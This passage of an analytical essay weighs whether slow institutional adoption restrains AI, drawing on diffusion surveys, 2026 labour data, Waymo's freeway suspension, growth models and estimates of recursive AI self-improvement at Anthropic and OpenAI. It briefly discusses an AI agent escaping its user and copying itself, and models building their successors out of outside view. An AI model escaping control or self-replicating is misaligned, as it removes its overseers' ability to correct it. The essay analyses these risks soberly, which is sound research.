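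Mistakes also do more harm in the real world than in a simulation. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, taught itself within hours to play chess better than any human, because it could lose any number of games against itself without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which supplied data to improve the software. That loop took more than 20 years, because each round put unfinished cars on the road among real people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay wherever AI needs trials on people, as in testing drugs or economic policies.

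Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten. A new employee gradually learns which customers expect a phone call and which rules everyone ignores, but a model can't learn this from documents. Each organization may therefore have to teach its own AI, and privacy rules can stop organizations from sharing those lessons.

Safety rules hold back adoption. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses of AI. Diffusion can be slower still, because it may depend on many people changing together. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it. This confirms that institutions can hold a technology back for decades,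 but it is awkward for Brand because they have held back a change most people would welcome, and he needs them to hold back dangerous ones.

### Factories, risk scores and hospitals

The main historical evidence is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), reports that electric motors still provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took roughly another 20 years to reach half. The full productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's station opened.

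A steam-driven factory had one engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. Owners gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This required new layouts, different training and more freedom for workers, and firms had to work out the details by experiment.

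So reorganization can take much longer than invention. But part of the delay came from the buildings, since an owner with a sound steam-driven factory had good reason to wait until it wore out. Whether AI adoption takes as long depends on whether companies' habits last as long as those factories did.

Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning in consequential decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression, which adds up a few weighted facts about a person. Few used more complex methods, and none used the transformer, the design behind language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion lags decades behind innovation in such areas, and that a major reason is safety, because complex models are harder to test.

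The list counts kinds of use, so it doesn't show how many decisions each method affects. Caution also may not be the main explanation. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 160 teams used detailed records on thousands of families to predict how the families would fare. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four variables. An agency that got results like these would probably keep the simple method even if no rule required it.

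Their hospital example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, sold a tool to warn doctors about sepsis that looked accurate in Epic's own tests. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it against about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It also used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helps a model sort old records but is no use for warning doctors.

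This is a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but weaker evidence that they do, because the tool was already in wide use when outsiders found the fault.

### Wide but shallow use

The essay's most quoted figures are about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate is based on the assumption that people are 25% more productive while using the tools.

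These figures are out of date. They come from a nationally representative survey that is repeated every quarter, and *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports a later result: 54.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Use at work has also grown. By late 2024, 27% of workers had used it for their jobs in the previous week, though only 10% used it every workday, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). By the second quarter of 2026, the weekly figure was nearly 40%, according to Dror Poleg's chart of the same series. Poleg notes that the share of working hours spent using generative AI is rising more slowly, and that the time savings are people's own estimates.

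In a newer study, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) broke down AI use by occupation and task. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the paper describes adoption as both widespread and shallow. It reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

Employers report even less change. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms said AI had no effect on their productivity or employment (The Indian Express, *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, February 2026). The same article quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling the spread of AI "sort of surprisingly slow". In November 2026, the historian Lee Vinsel told fellow historians in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people were taking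 up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

Critics object that factories are the wrong comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) compares AI to search engines, smartphones and social media, which spread within years because users needed no new buildings. The paper also argues that surveys of individuals miss use by businesses. If a bank's software sends thousands of documents to a model overnight, no worker will report that use in a survey.

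Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to learn what to do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant availability has removed one obstacle and probably sped up diffusion slightly. The surveys mostly support them on how deeply people use AI. But weekly use at work rose from 27% to nearly 40% in about a year and a half, much faster than motors spread through factories.

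### Whether harm has to wait for adoption

Slow adoption restrains AI's effects only if those effects depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor state this premise: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." If they are right, AI research could speed up tenfold without daily life changing much faster, because the same offices, hospitals and courts would still have to adopt the results.

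Researchers' forecasts may be weaker evidence for this distinction than they seem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The paper attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is doubtful, because respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The 69-year gap may reflect the wording of the questions more than slow diffusion.

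The premise is also more plausible for benefits than for harms. A new medicine helps people only after trials, approval and prescriptions. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers needs no approval, and a single success may do serious harm. Average use across the economy is a poor measure of such risks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing societies to withstand shocks they can't predict. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when the question is whether a civilization can absorb the technology.

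An AI system could cause harm even if its developer never released it, just as the fallout from the American nuclear test of 1954 came from a bomb that was still experimental. AI companies are usually the first users of their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's coding tools progressed from writing short snippets to writing entire files, and warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Such a system would not need customers, and it would run on the company's own computers under the company's own rules.

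Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an AI agent that escapes from an obscure user and copies itself. They treat it as misalignment, in which an AI acts against its users' intentions, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect audits, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs to keep most systems under control. They could also save the premise by counting internal use as deployment, but the premise would then no longer be very reassuring, because customers, regulators and courts would have little chance to intervene.

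Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, raises a different problem in *Lab vs. Life* (2025). Factory owners had to rearrange their factories around the electric motor, but a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to the job. A few fast adopters could also outcompete cautious rivals. Newman cites Uber, which disregarded taxi laws. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports him. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, so users didn't have to change their habits.

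Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to Newman comes from software engineering, where AI is furthest along and few regulations restrict it. Their *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that a person will answer for. AI has greatly sped up only the coding. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

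Simple arithmetic explains most of that gap. Narayanan estimates that writing and fixing code was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly, the other two thirds would take as long as before, so a team could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. In general, if a share h of the work stays at human speed, the largest possible speed-up is 1/h:

| Share of work left at human speed | Largest possible speed-up |
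|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 100 |

The work that still depends on people acts as a brake on AI, and faster code-writing alone can't release it. As Brand hoped, the slow part sets the pace however fast the rest becomes. But the brake weakens quickly as the human share of the work shrinks, and it disappears if that share reaches zero. People might see little effect from automating the first half of a job and a very large one from automating the last tenth.

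People still do the deciding and delivering partly because AI is unreliable, which better engineering could change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI became reliable, people could use law and shared norms to keep humans accountable, so their claim is partly a recommendation. A society could choose to keep people in these roles, but each firm would save money by being the first to replace them with AI.

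Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most deeply with people who expect AI to improve itself. Scott Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects this self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits lie outside the AI. For example, developing a treatment often requires clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and improving a model's design doesn't remove the need for them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly suggests that many barriers to adoption will be harder to overcome than people assume, even with better models.

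Narayanan and Kapoor have become a little more guarded about self-improving AI. In the main text of their 2025 guide, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and they admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026, Narayanan put the exception in his opening statement, saying the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But his exception covers the kind of loop that Brand said people need not fear.

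He made another concession that month in Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. Researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to social media, he said, and they will have to respond faster to AI. So he wants technology to spread slowly but doesn't want governments to be slow, whereas Brand tends to treat the two as parts of the same arrangement.

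### Jobs and output in 2026

If slow adoption is damping AI's effects, models should improve rapidly while employment and productivity change only modestly. That is mostly what happened in 2026. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026). That growth rate is close to the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

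These figures rule out a sudden economy-wide collapse in employment, but they can't explain why none happened. The totals would look the same whether institutions were restraining a powerful technology or firms didn't find it very useful yet. A modest effect could also go unnoticed. The top of the 2024 estimate, 0.875 percentage points, would be hard to detect if it built up over several years, because productivity growth often varies by that much.

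In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries that used AI more had faster productivity growth in both the United States and Europe, but they found no clear link between AI use and employment. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth. Well-run industries may both grow faster and adopt new tools sooner.

*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Allen described a similar fall in labour's share during the pause in British wages early in the Industrial Revolution. AI is only one possible cause of the American decline, but if it is contributing, low unemployment could hide a shift of income from workers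 to owners.

Counts of layoffs caused by AI may be too high or too low. Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. Some of those companies may be exaggerating AI's role, since 59% of American hiring managers in a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor admitted to emphasizing AI because it sounds better than money trouble. New York's official mass-layoff notices have included a checkbox about AI since March 2025. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though companies also have reasons to leave it blank.

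Layoffs may be a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because a firm can shrink more cheaply by not replacing people who leave. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they estimate it would have without AI. Slower hiring mainly hurts people looking for their first job.

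Studies of young workers disagree about how much this is happening. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number employed had not discernibly dropped. Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

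These results conflict less than they seem to, because the French study counts new permanent contracts separately from people already employed. If few people leave their jobs, hiring can fall without reducing total employment. The Canadian finding is the best reason for caution, since it suggests that a general slump in hiring explains part of the decline. Central banks were raising interest rates sharply when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two in a study that starts its comparison then. I don't think the three studies together justify an estimate of the size of AI's effect, but an effect on young people in exposed jobs seems more likely than not.

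A large effect is more likely to show up in call centres, because chatbots can already handle many routine calls. Revelio Labs (October 2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, put worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. That is a fall of about 2% a year, slow enough that ordinary turnover could account for much of it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, but usually for less pay.

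The decline began in rich countries, so some of the work may have moved abroad instead of disappearing. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reports that firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association there. Some professions have grown while using AI heavily. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models by 2025, mostly in radiology. Yet Prospect reported that the group had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

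The labour evidence so far mostly supports absorption, though some people have lost out. It is weaker evidence about damping, because AI systems that can work alone for long periods are new and firms have had little time to reorganize around them.

### Driverless cars in California

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, is the clearest case of a slow institution directly restraining AI. It grew out of a project Google started in 2009. In 2025, Newman noted that its cars still weren't available for freeway driving or in snow. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*).

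On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. Carscoops (November 2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix.

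This is almost exactly what Brand describes. A fault appeared in a fast-growing business, a regulator withdrew permission for the part that had gone wrong, and the rest of the business continued. Narayanan and Kapoor had already used driverless cars to argue that safety and commercial success go together. Their example was Cruise, which fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

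But slow adoption can also do harm. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways as well, each month of delay results in injuries that driverless cars would have prevented. Americans drive 270 million miles in about 45 minutes, so the evidence is still thin for the rarest and worst accidents.

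California's regulators also had advantages they would lack with most AI. Driverless cars are visible, operate in a known place, and need a permit before they can carry anyone. The highway patrol could see the fault for itself. An AI model doing research inside the company that built it needs no such permit, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows what it is doing.

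## Whether AI progress can feed on itself

An AI model that does research at the company that built it may help design its successor, which may then do the research better. If each step makes the next one quicker, progress could keep speeding up even if the company never hired another researcher or bought another chip. Brand's fourth premise is that slow institutions will stop this kind of self-sustaining acceleration. But some feedback loops die out even when no laws or customs restrain them, so we first need to know how strong a loop must be to keep going.

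### Three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of a technology, and suppose it improves at the rate

dA/dt = cA^p

The constant c sets the speed at the start, and p measures how much the technology contributes to its own improvement. A's percentage growth rate is cA^(p-1). If p is below 1, that rate falls as A rises, though A keeps growing. If p is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity on a definite date.

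For example, if p is 1.5 and A starts at 1, the solution is

A = 1/(1 - ct/2)²

and the bottom of the fraction reaches zero at t = 2/c. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so endlessly many doublings fit into a finite time. With c at 0.1 a year, all three kinds of growth begin at 10% a year, and it is hard to tell them apart at first:

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
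| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

No real technology becomes infinite, because growth needs electricity, materials and people's time. The equation holds only while these are plentiful. As they run short, p falls and the system changes to a slower kind of growth before the date arrives. The date is still useful as a deadline by which something has to change.

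Change can be slow even when p is above 1. From the same start, A reaches infinity after 1/((p-1)c) years, which is 20 years when p is 1.5, a century when p is 1.1 and a thousand years when p is 1.01. Growth with p below 1 can be very fast for a while if c is large. A legislature with five years to act should therefore care at least as much about the current speed of change as about whether p is above 1.

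### Two earlier deadlines

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They had fitted an equation to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 - t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and the curve corresponds to a p of about 2. Von Foerster's explanation was that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive, whereas animals mostly compete for a fixed supply of food.

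For a while the forecast looked too low. The equation gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion. But growth had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and was slowing. For 2020 the equation gives about 27 billion people, while the actual population was 7.8 billion. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people and its population was growing by less than 1% a year.

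The loop stopped because people had fewer children. The average woman had about five in the early 1960s and has a little over two now. This is one of the better cases for Brand's fourth premise, since customs about family size are part of culture and changed without a famine. But parents often had their own reasons to want fewer children, while an AI company profits from keeping its loop going.

In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues compared cities of different sizes and found that wages, patents and output rose faster than population, with an exponent β of about 1.15. A city twice as large produced about 11% more per person, but it also had more serious crime per person. The exponent for roads and cables was about 0.8, so larger cities needed less of them per person. In the paper's model, a city growing this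 way must make major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid stagnation or collapse.

In their model, a city of size N grows according to

dN/dt = aN^β - bN

where the first term represents what the city produces and the second the cost of maintaining it. If β is below 1, the city levels off, much as an animal stops growing. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough, N heads for infinity at a finite date. Since resources are limited, growth must stop first, and the model city then collapses unless a major innovation changes a or b and restarts the clock. Each restart begins with a larger city, so the next deadline comes sooner. With β at 1.15, a city ten times as large has roughly 30% less time, and avoiding collapse requires innovations at ever shorter intervals.

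Brand expects civilization to carry on after slow institutions stop a runaway loop, but in the city model, stopping causes the collapse.

But the evidence for the model is weak where it matters most. Comparing cities at one date doesn't show what happens to one city as it grows. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues found in *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015) that the exponents in England and Wales depended on where city boundaries were drawn and were often close to 1, which would remove the deadline. Cities can also shrink without collapsing. New York lost about 800,000 people in the 1970s and nearly went bankrupt, but it kept its courts, schools and subway.

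### The loop inside AI research

Whether p is above 1 for AI research is partly a question of measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks p into parts that researchers could in principle estimate. Tom Cunningham works at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, and most of his co-authors are university economists.

In the model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to train an AI system to a given level. It has risen a great deal. By 2026, matching the 2019 system GPT-2 at predicting text took about 1/700 of the original training time.

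The model relies on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In dA/dt = cA^p, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to A is p, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is again that the total elasticity exceeds 1.

Better algorithms affect the next improvement in two ways. The first is direct: past discoveries can make further ones easier or harder to find. In most industries, discoveries have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So even chips, one of Brand's examples of self-accelerating technology, kept improving at a steady percentage rate only because companies kept adding researchers.

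The second is what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. To get the strength of the loop, one multiplies the elasticities along it. The condition is then:

direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up improvements by 0.3%. The loop contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, for a total of 0.8. AI then helps AI research considerably, but progress will still slow in percentage terms once the company stops adding people and chips. If the 0.3% rises to 0.45%, the total becomes 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself.

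AI can do much of the work of improving AI without setting off a runaway loop. Even full automation may not be enough, because discoveries could get harder faster than the machines improve. I. J. Good overlooked this possibility when he claimed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. A runaway loop could also start before full automation, since the total could pass 1 while people still do part of the research.

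### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by rearranging the condition into three numbers whose product must exceed 1.

The first is the return to research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and that research inputs, meaning staff and computing power for experiments, tripled too. That gives a return of about 1, so 10% more research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 10%.

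The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute (the computing power used in training) grows by a factor of 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so one extra point takes about 15% (1/6.5) more efficiency.

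The third is unknown. Since 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort, the loop sustains itself if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, are one point apart, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI sped up engineers, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% a point, which puts the strength of the loop at roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, it works out to about 4% a point.

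The paper's conclusion that the loop falls short is a reasonable best guess, but it depends on uncertain estimates. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points raised productivity by only a tenth, the last eight would have multiplied it by about 3.6, which is slightly above the threshold. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The paper also lists a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole training process. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point, if real, would already exceed it.

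Other data suggest the opposite. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs implies a lower return to research and a higher threshold, but nobody outside the company can say how much higher without knowing the starting share.

### Limits on the loop

The elasticities can also change as the feedback loop continues. If research needs several inputs that can't replace one another, the scarcest one limits the pace of progress, much as a software team that has automated its coding is still limited by how fast it can decide what to build and deliver it.

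People may limit AI progress if AI can run experiments but can't tell which ones are worth running. Compute for experiments may be another limit. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only about 10% to final training runs. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to divide its chips among them. High-quality data might also run short, although AI may be able to produce some of it.

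Training compute may matter more than the basic model allows, because some new algorithms help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic quality (A). If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect.

They also describe growth spurts. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost only halves. The loop might meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while the easy gains last, then stop meeting it. During such a spurt, an observer would have trouble telling it from the start of a much larger acceleration.

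But better models also bring in money, which pays for more chips, data and staff. The 15% threshold leaves out this slower economic loop, so it may understate the total feedback. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year over the previous decade, which gives some idea of the scale.

Several of these limits have little to do with slow institutions. A shortage of good ideas, or a step that AI can't improve, would stop the loop even in a country with no laws. Brand's conclusion could be right even if his fourth premise is wrong. In Allen's account of British industrialization, for example, the loop ended when capital caught up. Limits on electricity, building permits and investment are closer to what Brand had in mind. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

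How well that brake works depends on how much the loop needs larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the growth of model capabilities in recent years has come mainly from algorithmic progress. He also discloses that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. If he is right, limiting the size of training runs would slow AI less than many people expected. But he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage could hold back the experiments that produce better algorithms.

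### Acceleration that stays inside AI research

Even if the loop sustains itself, the effects might stay mostly inside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with work in the rest of the economy. The core loop needs only the narrow kind. An AI could become very good at making training cheaper but stay mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

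This is the most exact version available of Brand's claim that disruption stays local. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how their link to efficiency changes. Suppose the loop's total is 1.1, so AI research is accelerating by itself. If each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens the link by 0.2%, the figure for broad capabilities is 1.1 - 0.2 = 0.9, so they improve ever more slowly in percentage terms even as algorithms improve ever faster. The link might weaken if AI can practise on algorithms by itself but needs scarce real-world data to learn other jobs.

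There is some evidence of such a split. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models keep improving quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but do worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

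But narrow capabilities can do harm outside the laboratory. It is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so an acceleration limited to checkable tasks would probably include hacking. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, names cybersecurity and mathematics as fields where recent models have developed transformative abilities.

A narrow acceleration may also be unstable. AI research needs judgment about which problems matter, so if AI never acquires that judgment, people remain a bottleneck and the feedback loop may weaken. If AI does acquire it, the same skill will probably be useful in many other jobs. If AI also found a way to learn from far fewer examples, the shortage of real-world data could stop limiting it to narrow abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in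 the near term, which seems right, but a narrow one could lead to a broad one.

In this kind of containment, the disturbance stays local because the technology is bad at other things, not because slow institutions hold it back. Better engineering could remove that limitation.

### The speed of AI progress in 2026

A model's time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

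That is extremely fast, but a steady doubling is exponential growth, not self-sustaining acceleration. It has also happened while companies were adding staff and chips, so it can't show what would happen if those inputs stopped growing. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. He says the gap between OpenAI's data and the popular extrapolations widened from June to October.

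The best evidence of feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, according to extracts quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains that they attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

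Research speed can double without a self-sustaining loop. Suppose each gain in speed improves AI enough to produce a further gain k times as large. If k is below 1, the gains add up to 1 + k + k² + ..., or 1/(1 - k), just as failures do in a cascade. With k at 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays there. The 0.56 implied by the engineers' fourfold gain would eventually produce a speed-up of about 2.3, fairly close to what METR found. The comparison is rough because it ignores the separate effect of growing training compute. It also can't rule out a stronger loop, since with k above 1 the speed-up would pass through twofold and keep growing.

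METR's estimate is uncertain for other reasons. It falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as more data arrived. Outsiders also can't check the most important steps, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

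Staff surveys give much higher figures. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). If productivity really doubled between those two models, that would meet the 15% threshold as long as the models were less than about 4.5 points apart. But the company's measured progress only doubled, so people are probably overestimating their own gains, and something else in the research process is probably holding them back.

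OpenAI's figures seem to show an even sharper change. OpenAI measures pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

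However, OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers a similar explanation, suggesting that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research it had saved up. If so, the change was a burst of catching up, and people did most of the work.

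Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do, because it leaves out the later training that teaches a model to reason. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan's figures show OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 with almost the same loss, although o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which might explain why the loss broke its trend when two broader indices did not. A sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't mean that AI is progressing seven times as fast.

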